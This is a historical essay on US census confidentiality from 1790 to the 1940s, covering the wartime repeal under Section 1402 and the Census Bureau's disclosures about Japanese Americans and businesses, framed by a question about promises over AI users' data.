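# Census Confidentiality, Its Wartime Repeal, and Promises About AI Users' Data

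## The census pledge and how a promise about data can bind

In August 1943 the United States Treasury asked for a list of the people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington, D.C. The Census Bureau supplied one from the 1940 census, with names, addresses, occupations and citizenship (Hawes, Eltinge and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"*). When those residents answered the census, the law allowed their answers to be used only for statistics. Congress lifted that restriction for the war in March 1942, so the disclosure was lawful. Companies that run AI chatbots now store users' conversations under their own promises, and the 1943 disclosure raises the question of who could undo those promises in a national emergency, and by what steps.

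The US Constitution requires a census, a count of the population, every ten years. In *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, Ruggles and Magnuson (2023) count six questions in the first census, in 1790, and 65 on population and housing in 1940. Answering is compulsory. Under the law in force in 1940, an adult who refused risked a fine of up to $100, sixty days in jail, or both. Because people could not protect themselves by refusing to take part, they relied heavily on what the government said it would do with their answers. Such a commitment, whether made in a policy, a contract or a law, is a data-use promise.

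### Four sources of protection

A data-use promise can rest on a public statement, a contract, a statute or a constitutional right. American law treats them very differently.

| Source | Whom it binds | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement or company policy | Its maker, and often only as a matter of reputation | The maker, alone | Lost trust; for a company, sometimes a regulator's action for deceiving customers |
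| Contract | The parties to it | The parties together, though consumer terms often let the company make changes on notice | A lawsuit for money, occasionally a court order to keep the bargain |
| Statute | Whoever its text covers | The legislature | Whatever penalty or right to sue the legislature provided |
| Constitutional right | Government, and as a rule not private companies | Normally two thirds of both houses of Congress plus three quarters of the states; also the courts, by reading the text differently | A court can void the law, stop the officials, keep evidence out of a trial or, in narrower cases, award damages |

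A promise about data can rest on a company policy, a contract and a statute at once, and the stronger commitments override the weaker ones. A company may pledge in its privacy policy never to hand over a conversation and repeat the pledge in its terms of service. Neither commitment binds a prosecutor, who was no party to it, and a court will not enforce a contract term that would require the company to defy a valid law. A statute can bind the officials who want the data, but only within the limits of its wording. The current census law, described on the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, restricts what census staff may do with answers and who in government may demand copies. It puts no duty on a shop or telephone company that knows the same facts about the same people.

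Most of the remedies in the table apply only after the data has been shared, and damages cannot undo the disclosure. They also require a breach, and the 1943 disclosure did not breach the census law because Congress had already changed it.

Congress could not have made the rule permanent by ordinary legislation. Each new Congress holds all the lawmaking power the Constitution grants, and when two statutes conflict, courts generally apply the later one. If the Congress of 1929 had been able to forbid the repeal of its census law, a bare majority could have bound every later majority, which the Constitution allows only through amendment. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall treated it as beyond dispute that a legislature cannot bind its successors through general legislation, although he also held that Georgia could not cancel the titles of people who had bought land under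 an earlier grant. Someone who answers a census question has a weaker claim than someone who holds a land title, because courts presume that a statute sets a policy the legislature can change, and they require clear evidence before reading it as a contract with the people it benefits.

Between 1909 and 1929, Congress three times repealed a census law that it had written for all future censuses about ten years earlier. The *1909 Census Act* repealed an 1899 law for the twelfth "and subsequent censuses" and replaced it with one for the thirteenth "and subsequent decennial censuses". Congress repealed that law in 1919, and *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (1929) repealed the 1919 law.

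### Businesses got the promise first

The early census was not confidential. From 1790 to 1840 the law required enumerators to post their returns in two public places so that neighbours could spot mistakes. The objections came from factory owners. So many withheld information in 1820 that Congress dropped the manufacturing questions in 1830, and when the questions returned in 1840 officials assured businesses that their information would be safe, according to the Census Bureau's *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats* (2020). Public posting of household returns ended with the 1850 count.

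Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace the modern principle of confidentiality to concern for business returns. In October 1880 Francis Amasa Walker, the superintendent of the census, was fighting a rumour that his office was connected with the Bradstreet Commercial Agency, which dealt in commercial information. He told the public that no such agency or other person had seen or would see "a single figure in the returns of any manufacturer". His statement had some legal backing, because Congress had set a fine of up to $500 for enumerators who disclosed statistics of property or business.

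Ordinary residents got much less protection. For the same 1880 census, Congress required officials to file lists of each person's name, age, sex and colour with the county clerk. From 1890, local governments could buy such lists, with birthplace added, for 25 cents per hundred names.

Sylvester and Lohr (2005) argue in *The Security of Our Secrets* that confidentiality served mainly to get people to cooperate, and that in law it was "little more than a tool for fostering trust". The record fits their argument well. A newspaper item headed *Wrong Census Views*, about a count due to begin on 15 April (the date of the 1910 census), reported that many people expected their answers to bring higher taxes or legal trouble. The Bureau had prepared an official statement to calm them, because such fears would have made the count less accurate. A promise made for this reason is most useful to the agency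 before people answer. Afterwards, the need for cooperation in the next census still gives the agency a real incentive to keep its promise, but that census may be years away.

The first legal limit on how the government itself could use census answers also came out of a fight over business records. In the first decade of the century the Census Bureau shared a department with the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies. The department's secretary ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to the investigators. The director refused, citing the pledge of secrecy, and the cabinet eventually backed him. (Anderson and Seltzer take this from the statistician Walter Willcox, who was writing in 1914 and allowed that his memory might be at fault.)

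Congress turned that position into law in the 1909 Act. Section 25 limited use of the information to "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", barred publications that would identify an establishment, and allowed only sworn census employees to examine the individual reports. These limits applied only to information given under the preceding section, which dealt with factories, mines, quarries and other productive businesses. No such clause covered the population schedules, the forms on which enumerators recorded people. An employee who disclosed personal answers without the director's authority faced up to two years in prison, but the director could give that authority. He could also send copies of population returns to governors and courts, and data to individuals for "genealogical or other proper purposes".

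### What "statistical purposes" means

Congress used the phrase for businesses in 1909, although Hawes and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at the Census Bureau, suggest that it may first appear in the 1929 Act. Congress left it undefined both times and defined it by statute only in 2002. Under that definition, a statistical purpose is describing or estimating the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. A use is non-statistical if it involves data in identifiable form and affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular person, as an arrest or a tax bill does.

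The census pledge limits both use, meaning what anyone may do with the answers, and access, meaning who may look at them. An agency can keep outsiders from seeing its files and still break the limit on use if its own staff search them for people to deport.

Microdata are records about identifiable individuals, such as a name with an address and a citizenship status. (Statisticians also use the word for files of individual records without names.) *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) rejects as provably false officials' long-held assumption that microdata needed guarding but published tables were mostly harmless. Using a small part of the tables from the 2010 census, Bureau staff rebuilt person-level records, and 91.8% of them matched the confidential file on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity, with most ages grouped into narrow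 bands. Still, a list of names is more useful than a table of counts to an official with a warrant to serve, and the disputes of the early twentieth century were about lists of names.

### Taft's proclamation and the First World War

According to the Census Bureau's *1910 Census Proclamation* page, President William Howard Taft issued the first presidential proclamation on the census on 15 March 1910, and the Bureau sent it to newspapers as a press release. *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the Bureau's own history, quotes it at length. Taft declared that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army or jury service, school attendance, immigration or the enforcement of any law, and that no person could "be harmed in any way" by answering.

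Taft promised much more than Congress had. Ruggles and Magnuson distinguish privacy, a person's control over what others learn, from confidentiality, a promise to keep the information from outsiders. They argue that the public has mostly worried about the government itself, which confidentiality does not restrain. Taft addressed that worry, but the statute then in force limited the use of business returns only, and the "heavy penalty" he mentioned for employees who disclosed answers did not apply to disclosures the director had approved.

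The pledge was tested in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and began drafting soldiers. A man's age determined whether he had to register, and the 1910 returns recorded the age his household had given years before anyone had a reason to misstate it. The Bureau supplied transcripts to the Department of Justice and local draft boards, often when a man was already under arrest for draft evasion. Census Director Samuel Rogers thought every branch of government should help secure full registration. Anderson and Seltzer report that Wilson administration officials argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law. Their argument is hard to fault under the statute as it stood.

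In the same period the Bureau gave the Provost Marshal General, who ran the draft, national estimates of the number of men in each age group. These were ordinary statistics and, unlike the transcripts, could not be used to find a particular man. Some transcripts helped the men they described, since people unsure of their own age also asked for copies, as did both sides in court cases about the draft.

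A legal opinion of 26 June 1917 had approved the practice. It left the director free to give draft officials names and ages, on the ground that "it did not appear that any person would be harmed". The lawyer had in effect taken up Taft's own test and found that a transcript for the draft authorities passed it. A man on his way to prison might have disagreed. (The Bureau's history credits the opinion to the Solicitor General, but its source is a 1920 letter to the Commerce Secretary from an acting solicitor, E.R. Magie, so the author may have been a departmental lawyer.)

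In the 1919 Act, Congress changed the law slightly, providing that information furnished under it must in no case be "used to the detriment of the person or persons" it concerned. This ban, which later histories tend to associate with 1929, was already in force when the Department of Justice asked census officials in Toledo, Ohio, for residents' citizenship from the 1920 count, to use in deportation cases. The count was still under way. The legal advice was again that the director had discretion, and that he could also consider whether the request would interfere with the count.

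The advice described the director as a "custodian or guardian" who must keep the information from use "for private purposes to the harm or detriment" of those who gave it. Deportation is clearly a detriment, but the wording suggests that the lawyer thought the ban covered private misuse and not government business, though this is a guess from one sentence. It is unclear whether Toledo's answers were ever handed over. Hawes and colleagues list deportation among the frequent uses of census data in these years, but they rely on the Bureau's history, which describes the request and the advice but doesn't mention that any data was delivered.

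Other disclosures in the 1920s were routine. In 1921 states and local organisations campaigning against illiteracy paid for lists of names and addresses, and the Bureau assigned clerks to compile them. Census Director William Steuart admitted to Willcox in 1922 that his staff were "regularly furnishing" children's ages to the Internal Revenue Bureau, which used them to enforce a tax on businesses that employed child labour. Steuart disliked the practice. Most people would probably have approved of both purposes, which may partly explain why the exceptions accumulated so easily.

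### The 1929 Act and the Women's Bureau

In June 1929, with the support of census officials, Congress closed the main gap in the law by limiting the use of residents' answers to statistics for the first time. In the 1919 Act, the use limit had still applied only to information from organisations, given under "the next preceding section". Section 11 of the new Act applied it to everything furnished "under the provisions of this Act", and the ban on publishing identifiable information now protected any "establishment or individual".

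Section 18 still let the director give governors and courts certified copies of population returns, and give individuals data for genealogical "or other proper purposes". He could also prepare special compilations for state and local officials or private concerns. The same section kept the ban on detrimental use. An employee who disclosed answers without the director's authority committed a felony, as under the 1919 Act, and faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. Anderson (2022), in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, finds it typical of most of the nation's history that the law set out how officials could release individual answers while forbidding tables that identified anyone. Hawes and colleagues call section 18 "seemingly contradictory" beside section 11. One way to reconcile them is to read section 18 as a closed list of exceptions,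 which does not include federal departments.

In 1930 the Women's Bureau, part of the Department of Labor, asked the Census Bureau for the names, addresses, occupations and employment status of women living in Rochester, New York. The Census Bureau passed the request to Attorney General William D. Mitchell, who decided on 29 September that the new law did not allow the release. The Census Bureau later refused similar requests from law-enforcement and security agencies. One agency wanted to know which residents of a Washington neighbourhood were foreign-born, because the government was considering an official residence there. Others wanted to check addresses that suspects in drug or immigration cases had offered as alibis.

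Mitchell's opinion is good evidence that the use limit worked. He enforced it even though the Women's Bureau had no evident wish to harm anyone in Rochester, and the later refusals show that it also held against police. But in 1930 he was weighing only a peacetime request from a small agency. And an Attorney General's opinion only interprets the law for the executive branch, so it could not protect the data if the law changed. Anderson and Seltzer judge that the standard remained "precarious", with regulators and some members of Congress still asking why individual answers should be off limits when the public need was strong enough.

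### The punched card

By this time the Bureau had been counting people by machine for forty years. Herman Hollerith, a young engineer who had worked on the 1880 census, devised the system in time for the 1890 count. Robert C. Davis, a sociologist who wrote a history of census confidentiality for a federal advisory committee on personal data, outlines how it worked. An enumerator filled in a paper schedule by hand. Clerks then punched a card for each person, in columns that matched the census classifications, and a machine counted the cards electrically.

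The card therefore carried codes for the place and for whatever the Bureau meant to count, such as sex, age, race, birthplace or citizenship. It did not carry the person's name, which was no use in a table and stayed on the schedule with the street address.

That made a card anonymous to a stranger, but much less so to the Bureau, which also held the schedules. If an official wanted the names of one city's residents who belonged to a particular group, clerks could sort the cards by machine using the code for that group. The place codes on the selected cards would then tell them which schedules to pull, so they would not have to search every schedule in the city. The schedules for one enumeration district made a manageable stack, because a single enumerator covered the district and the 1929 Act required the count in any city of 2,500 people or more to be finished within two weeks. A clerk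 could read down the lines until the entries matched a card, then copy out the name.

The founding documents contain no claim that coding would protect the public. Taft did not mention cards or codes in 1910, and neither did President Herbert Hoover in his 1929 proclamation, which repeats most of Taft's wording. The 1909 Act mentions mechanical devices in its clauses on buying the equipment and on hiring and paying its operators, but not in its clauses on confidentiality. The closest thing to a technical assurance is a much older statement about printed tables, in the 1840 instructions to enumerators, that "the figures stand opposite no man's name".

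The idea that the cards protected people came from Davis, decades later. He thought Hollerith's system probably "enhanced the anonymity" of census data because it put the original return one step further from the finished statistics, though he added that it also let the government collect more about each person. That is a reasonable description of daily work in the tabulating room, but the system gave no protection against the Bureau itself or anyone the Bureau was free to help. Taft and Hoover had told the public what the census was for and reminded people that employees who disclosed information would face a heavy penalty, but Congress could rewrite the law behind both assurances.

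## How Congress removed the protection, 1939 to 1942

In late 1939, soon after war broke out in Europe, the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed an amendment to the 1929 Act. The Census Bureau had been refusing their requests for information. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), wrote in an April 1940 memo that the Census Bureau had absolutely refused numerous requests for information about people under investigation. One of the cases involved a Japanese American. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 reply to an article on the Census Bureau's wartime conduct, reports that Hoover gave these refusals as the reason for the amendment.

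The draft would have opened census records, including individual reports, to the FBI and to army and naval intelligence. It covered espionage "and other matters relating to the national defense", a phrase with no obvious limit. The Attorney General, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy would have needed only to believe that access would serve "the public welfare", so the head of a department that wanted the records would have judged each request. The Census Bureau could not have refused, because under the draft the records "shall be available".

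Officials were already arguing about how far agencies should share data. The president's Bureau of the Budget coordinated federal statistics, and Stuart Rice, who ran its Division of Statistical Standards, wanted statistical agencies to share answers so that several of them could work from a single questionnaire. According to Anderson and Seltzer, whenever the statisticians suggested this, enforcement officials asked why they could not share the answers too. Rice and his colleagues responded with bills that would have restricted sharing for "taxation, regulation, or investigation", but Congress had passed none of them when the war began.

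Census Director William Lane Austin led the opposition to the Justice Department's draft, and the Commerce Department, which housed the Census Bureau, backed him. After several months of argument, the budget director, Harold D. Smith, advised President Franklin Roosevelt against sending the bill to Congress, and early in 1940 Roosevelt agreed. Officials feared that the amendment would make people less willing to answer the census that April, and they thought it unwise in a presidential election year. By the end of 1940 neither reason for waiting applied, because the enumerators had collected the answers and Roosevelt had won a third term.

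### A new director and a bill about industry

In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, had been an administrator in the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, and then Austin's confidential assistant. In that role he handled political patronage appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of taking office, Capt was working with the Commerce Secretary to revive the idea that Austin had helped defeat.

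The new clause became section 3 of S. 1627, a Senate bill mainly about a five-yearly census of industry and business. The bill moved quickly at first. Capt made a statement to a subcommittee on 26 June (Senate Commerce Committee, *Census of industry and business*, 1941), and Mead submitted the committee's report four days later (*Quinquennial census of industry and business*, 1941). The Senate passed the bill in August, four months before the United States entered the war.

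Section 3 allowed the use of any individual census report "in connection with the national defense program". The Commerce Secretary would write the rules, with the President's approval, and anyone who broke them risked a $500 fine, six months in jail or both. Anderson and Seltzer call this milder than the 1939 draft, and it did have more safeguards and leave control with the department that had collected the answers. But it dropped the list of three intelligence agencies, so the rules could have given any part of the government with a role in defence access to the reports.

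The bill stalled in the House. Capt supported it at hearings and other administration officials pressed for it, but it remained through the autumn of 1941 in a Census Committee that Anderson and Seltzer describe as "suspicious". The committee was apparently willing to consider some kind of release, since in July it had issued a report on a separate resolution, *Authorizing director of census to furnish certain information for national-defense purposes* (1941). But it did not send the Senate's broader clause to a vote, and the 1929 protections were still in force when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

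### From Pearl Harbor to the House Judiciary Committee

On 11 December Capt reminded Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones in a letter that the confidentiality rules still bound the Census Bureau, and he proposed an executive order to get around them. The public was not yet demanding such a step. The following March, a House committee wrote in *National Defense Migration* (1942) that for at least a month after the declarations of war, Americans had stayed relatively calm towards the "enemy aliens" among them, citizens of the countries the United States was now fighting.

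Capt's proposal also had a legal problem. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and it cannot repeal an act of Congress. The effort to get an order failed, whether or not for this reason.

At a meeting of the Census Advisory Committee in January 1942, Capt acknowledged that the law required him to keep information about individuals confidential. He then volunteered that he would give the defence authorities "further means of checking individuals" if they wanted the names of missing Japanese people, for whom he used a slur.

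The administration was by then preparing the Second War Powers bill, a collection of emergency measures, and Capt wanted the repeal included. The budget director refused to put it in the administration's draft, but Jones, as a cabinet member, could still write to Congress directly. Capt arranged for him to propose an amendment, which Jones sent on 4 February to Hatton Sumners, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. The Senate had already passed the bill, and Sumners's committee was considering it. The amendment would give other war agencies access to the information that the Commerce Department had obtained "under the seal of confidence". The Judiciary Committee approved it within about two days, although the Census Committee had held up a similar clause for months.

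The *New York Times* reported the vote on 7 February under the headline "Spy Data Sought From 1940 Census". Its reporter wrote that the committee had amended the bill "to take back the promise it made in 1940". Government agencies wanted information "particularly from Japanese and others" who had become enemy aliens, and officials thought it would help in "mopping up" people who had evaded evacuation orders. At that point the Justice Department issued the orders, which applied to enemy aliens in certain coastal areas. American law did not allow Japanese immigrants to become citizens, so the enemy aliens included people who had lived in the country for decades.

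On 19 February 1942, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which authorised the Secretary of War and his commanders to declare military areas and exclude anyone from them. The order did not name an ethnic group, but the Army used it to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government confined most of them in camps. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) puts the number affected during the war at 120,000, most of them US citizens.

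Some officials doubted at the time that removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast was necessary. Hoover argued that no one had made the security case for a mass evacuation. Lieutenant Commander K.D. Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had spent considerable time assessing the loyalty of Japanese Americans there, saw "no need for mass action". A federal commission concluded in 1982 that military necessity had not justified the order. Hoover's own complaints had helped start the campaign against census confidentiality, but he had wanted records on people his agents were already investigating, while supporters of the 1942 amendment were discussing how to find or check an entire population.

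Senator Warren Austin, a Vermont Republican, described that use on 13 March, at a hearing on a bill to punish people who disobeyed exclusion orders. He said the census would supply names and residences, so the Army could "compare its list of evacuees against the census" and learn whether the removal had been effective. A week later the *Washington Post* also connected the repeal with measures against Japanese Americans.

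Anderson and Seltzer conclude that people at the time identified Japanese Americans as the main target throughout the campaign. The evidence is strong for February and March 1942 but weaker for the earlier attempts. Hoover mentioned one Japanese American case among many refusals in his memo, and the 1941 clause was part of a bill about industry, at a time when new defence agencies needed production figures. The final law served both purposes, since war planners later used it to obtain confidential business returns.

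On 16 March the House agreed to the bill by 315 votes to 22, according to *77th Congress > House > Vote 100* in Voteview, a database of roll calls. The margin is little evidence of support for opening the census, because on that roll call members could oppose the census clause only by voting against the whole bill. The bill also gave soldiers free postage, changed the metal in the five-cent coin, eased naturalisation for foreigners in the armed forces and expanded the government's power to take property for the war. Roosevelt signed it on 27 March.

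On 21 March, before the law was signed, Capt sent a telegram to Calvert Dedrick, a senior Census Bureau statistician who was helping the Army with the removal. He authorised Dedrick to use any information available to him as the war effort required, "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". He added that it was important for the Bureau to receive public recognition for its work.

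Later leaders of the Census Bureau have objected to this account. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), Charles Louis Kincannon, the Bureau's director until 2008, complained that the two scholars "gratuitously raise doubts" about former leaders by treating a disorganised archive as a sign of conspiracy. His warning about drawing conclusions from missing files is reasonable, but it applies much less to the question of who sought the repeal, because Capt left a memo, a telegram and a record of testimony.

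### What Section 1402 allowed

The census clause became Section 1402, in a part of the Act titled "Utilization of Vital War Information". It had stricter penalties and a longer list of possible recipients than either of the two earlier proposals.

| | Justice Department draft, 1939 | S. 1627, section 3, 1941 | Section 1402, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could obtain records | The FBI, army intelligence and naval intelligence | Anyone the rules allowed | Any branch or agency of the government |
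| Who decided | The Attorney General, Secretary of War or Secretary of the Navy | The Commerce Secretary, through rules approved by the President | The Commerce Secretary, after a written request and under the President's regulations |
| Permitted purpose | Espionage cases and other national defence matters | The national defence program | The conduct of the war |
| Maximum penalty for misuse | None in the clause | $500 and six months in jail | $1,000 and two years in prison |

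Section 1402 begins "notwithstanding any other provision of law", an override clause that displaces earlier protections without having to list them. Courts often apply a clear-statement presumption, which holds that a general law does not cancel a specific protection unless it does so explicitly. If Congress had merely told departments to cooperate in the war, a lawyer could have argued, much as Attorney General Mitchell had in 1930, that the census law still limited answers to statistical use. Section 1402 left almost no room for that argument because it named the Commerce Department's records and overrode every other law on the subject. It overrode the ban on using answers to a person's detriment as well as the limit to statistical use.

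Congress applied the section to any record, or any information in it, "now or hereafter in the possession of the Department of Commerce". "Now" covered the answers people had given in 1940 under the old rules. Congress could have kept faith with those people by opening only answers collected after March 1942, but officials wanted the 1940 returns. "Hereafter" covered whatever the department collected next, and Section 1401 let the President order special wartime surveys. Anyone who refused to answer one risked sixty days in jail and a fine of up to $500, five times the maximum fine for refusing the 1940 census.

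Under Section 1402 the records "may be made available", so the Commerce Secretary could still refuse a request, which the 1939 draft would not have allowed. But the Secretary, a cabinet member, made that decision, and a census director who resisted as Austin had could no longer block a request by citing the statute.

The Secretary could release records only if the head of the agency that wanted them asked in writing, for use "in connection with the conduct of the war". A local FBI agent could not get them with a telephone call, and in principle no agency could get them for ordinary tax or criminal cases. The test was otherwise loose. An agency did not have to show that it needed the information, that it suspected anyone of anything or that it had tried another source. No judge reviewed the request, and no one had to notify the people concerned. A request for a list of every member of an ethnic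 group in a city therefore met the test as easily as a request for the record of a single suspected spy.

The section made it a felony to disclose or use individual records contrary to the President's regulations, with the same maximum penalty as the 1929 Act. A clerk could still go to prison for leaking a name to a neighbour, but it was not an offence for an official to send thousands of names to another department by the approved route.

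The same Act gave war contractors somewhat more protection. When the government inspected their books, they could ask for confidential treatment, and officials then had to keep the information secret unless they determined that secrecy would harm national defence. Congress gave people who answered the census no similar right.

Section 1402 was due to expire on 31 December 1944, and Congress or the President could end it sooner, but it lasted until March 1947. Its expiry would prevent new requests, but Congress did not require agencies to return or destroy the information they had already received.

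### The President's rules for requests

Roosevelt issued the regulations on 9 May 1942 as Executive Order 9157, which reproduces Section 1402 of the *Second War Powers Act* (1942) and then sets out the procedure. The *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, printed the order on 13 May as *Regulations with respect to making available of records, schedules, reports, returns* (1942), so the rules were public.

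An agency's written request had to describe the records, name the official or office that would use them, and identify the person who would inspect or receive them. It also had to explain how the information would serve the war. The Commerce Secretary could hand over the original document, a copy, or just the information in it, or let the agency's representative read the file. He could attach conditions to protect confidentiality. The agency paid any extra costs, and it could not use the information for another purpose or show it to anyone the request did not cover.

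These were sensible controls for a records office, and they should have produced a file explaining each disclosure. But outside oversight covered only requests "of a statistical character". The agency had to send a copy of these to Rice's division in the Bureau of the Budget, and the Commerce Secretary had to report his decision there. Requests for names and addresses used to find people were not statistical and did not have to be reported outside the two departments involved, so the more dangerous requests received less scrutiny. Anderson and Seltzer suggest that Rice may have wanted the reports to restrain Capt, or simply to strengthen his own office's role in coordinating statistics. Agencies soon neglected the reporting requirement even for statistical requests.

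The order did not apply to information that no statute or regulation made confidential. The Census Bureau could give another agency a table of population counts without a written request, as long as the table did not identify anyone.

### Why the obstacles gave way

The Justice Department wanted access to individual census records in late 1939, but Congress did not grant it until March 1942. The delay had some value, because the law still barred the Army from seeing those records when Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, and for another five weeks.

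But the people who wanted the repeal could remove or avoid each obstacle without winning the argument over confidentiality. The administration replaced Austin with a director who favoured disclosure. Public cooperation became less urgent when the 1940 count ended. Capt and Jones bypassed the House Census Committee by attaching the clause to a bill before another committee, and the budget director by writing to that committee themselves.

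Responding to the statistician Hermann Habermann, Anderson and Seltzer accept his point that Congress could remove every legal protection for census data. But they add that the Roosevelt administration, especially the Census Bureau's own director, started the repeal, rather than Congress. If Austin had still been director, he probably could not have stopped Congress in the months after Pearl Harbor. But the Army and the FBI would have had to make the case for repeal themselves, and the Census Bureau could have testified against them.

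## What the Census Bureau handed over, and how it came to light

A Census Bureau statistician had already been working at the Army's West Coast headquarters for a month when Roosevelt signed the Second War Powers Act on 27 March 1942. The Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which the Army used to plan their removal. In August 1943 it gave the Secret Service a list of named people in and around Washington, D.C. The difference between counts and names matters because for decades the Bureau answered complaints about its help with the removal by denying that it had handed over names.

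### Counts for the Army, 1942

Officials were seeking figures on Japanese Americans before the United States entered the war. On 14 November 1941 John Franklin Carter, an adviser to Roosevelt, suggested that someone break down the 1940 census figures for people of Japanese descent "right down to counties". Anderson and Seltzer (2023), in *Before Pearl Harbor*, quote his complaint that no one had reliable numbers and that each district was compiling its own when the census already had them.

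On 17 December, ten days after Pearl Harbor, Capt sent the State Department unpublished data on Japanese Americans, according to Raymond Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission that later investigated the removal. The Bureau also duplicated the punched cards of everyone it had recorded as Japanese. The War Department's report on the removal, which Okamura quotes, dates the copying to shortly after the outbreak of war. If that is right, the Bureau had the cards ready before the Army began planning the removal.

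Calvert Dedrick, chief of the Bureau's Statistical Research Division, arrived at the Western Defense Command in San Francisco on 27 February 1942, eight days after Executive Order 9066. The Army then had the Bureau run special tabulations from the duplicate cards. The War Department's report called the 1940 census the most important single source of information before the removal, and said the tabulations became "the basis for the general evacuation and relocation plan". Tom Clark, a Justice Department official at the same headquarters and later a Supreme Court justice, remembered a census official pulling out raw files and showing him exactly how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

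Anderson and Seltzer call such figures mesodata, meaning counts for areas so small that officials can use them to find members of a group. Mesodata fall between microdata, the records of individuals, and macrodata, the totals for a country or a large region. With a count for one block, a soldier knew where to go and how many people to expect, which he could not have learned from a total for California. He could get their names by knocking on doors, and if fewer people turned up than the census had counted, he knew that some might be missing.

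The counts were probably most useful for finding citizens. A 1940 law required foreign nationals, but not citizens, to register with the government, and most of the people the Army removed were citizens.

Vincent Barabba, the Bureau's director in 1980, played down the importance of the duplicate cards in a memo that *Census Confidentiality and Privacy* reproduces. He wrote that the cards had only allowed the Bureau to produce the figures faster than its normal schedule. Nearly all the figures appeared in public reports in 1943, and the Bureau had published similar ones, in less detail, after the 1930 census. This is a weak defence. Okamura estimates that the Army had completed about 80% of the West Coast removal by July 1942, so figures published in 1943 would have come too late to plan it. The reports Barabba described also gave figures by county, while Clark remembered figures by block.

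### Seventy-nine names, August 1943

On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the Commerce Secretary for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. He was acting for the Secret Service, the Treasury agency that protected the President. The Bureau released the information seven days later, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, which reported the discovery in 2007. The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* reported that the list had 79 names. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, it also included each person's address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation. The punched cards did not carry names, so clerks must have taken them from the handwritten schedules.

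The official reason was a threat to Roosevelt's life. In March 1942, on a train from Los Angeles to the Manzanar camp in California, Juichi Uyemoto told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill the President. The remark came up at congressional hearings on alleged anti-American activities by Japanese Americans, and the Secret Service investigated. When Morgenthau wrote his letter, 17 months after the remark, Uyemoto was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia.

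The list seems unlikely to have helped that investigation. The Secret Service already knew who had made the threat and where he was. The 79 people on the list had the same ancestry as he did and lived in the same city as the President, and their addresses were more than three years old. The agency could hardly ignore a reported threat in wartime, and it may have wanted to know who lived near the White House, but that reason would have justified a list of almost any group in the city.

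What the Secret Service did with the names is not known. When the discovery became public, Anderson and Seltzer were searching the agency's records to find out whether it had put anyone on the list under surveillance. Anderson said this was still unclear.

No one has found a record of such a list for any other part of the country. Anderson and Seltzer found references to five later requests from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, but none concerned Japanese Americans. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, announced that the Bureau had given the FBI information about other people counted in 1940.

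Seltzer thought seven days was very fast for a bureaucracy and suggested "a well-established path", meaning the Bureau might have made similar disclosures before. The inference is reasonable, but any earlier disclosures may not have been about Japanese Americans. The Commerce Department approved some requests for business records in three or four days, so its staff were used to handling Section 1402 requests quickly.

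For the West Coast, the most suggestive document is an Army memo of 3 July 1942 that Okamura cites. It ordered Dedrick to confer with two officers about getting a list of certain people of Japanese ancestry from a naval commander, because the Army wanted to know where those people were. Okamura found it difficult to imagine how a census official could help locate particular people without using names and addresses, but he had no document showing what resulted from the meeting. Section 1402 was in force by then, so the Bureau could lawfully have searched its schedules for the Army if the Secretary of War had made a proper request.

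### Business records and the missing reports

The surviving evidence of disclosures about businesses is much fuller. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes between August 1942 and November 1945. The requests came from the Departments of Agriculture, Labor and the Treasury, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power and development agency) and four wartime agencies that managed production and prices. Five involved the names and addresses of firms, and the other four involved production figures for particular plants.

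The nine documented episodes are certainly an undercount. On 14 August 1942 Stuart Rice wrote to three agencies that had not been sending his office the required copies of their statistical requests. He listed 26 requests from the War Production Board, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission for information on plants that treated oils with sulphuric acid. At least 31 requests were therefore made in the 96 days after Roosevelt issued the regulations, all before the earliest of the nine episodes.

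Anderson and Seltzer calculate that at that rate, agencies would have made about 600 requests for business data alone while Section 1402 was in force. The figure is only a rough guide, because war planners may have asked for more in the first months, while they were setting up their programmes, and Rice counted requests rather than disclosures.

The Commerce Department was no better at reporting its decisions to Rice. Anderson and Seltzer found no such report in the Budget Bureau's archives and only one in the Commerce Department's, from 1944. Once the transfers became routine, agencies often skipped the Commerce Secretary's office and went straight to census officials.

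Some of the formal requests were very vague. On 17 August 1942 Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, asked for the "confidential industrial and economic information" his agency needed and said his statistics director would supply the details later. The President's regulations required each request to describe the records sought, and Nelson's letter barely did. A Commerce Department official passed the letter to Capt "for appropriate action" the next day, three days before the department formally agreed.

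In February 1943 the Treasury's War Savings Staff asked for lists of department stores, furniture shops and other retailers so it could send them posters advertising war bonds. The Commerce Department said the request had to come from Morgenthau, as head of the Treasury, but that "to avoid delays" it was already preparing and forwarding the lists. Morgenthau's letter came almost three weeks later, and Commerce replied that the Treasury already had the lists.

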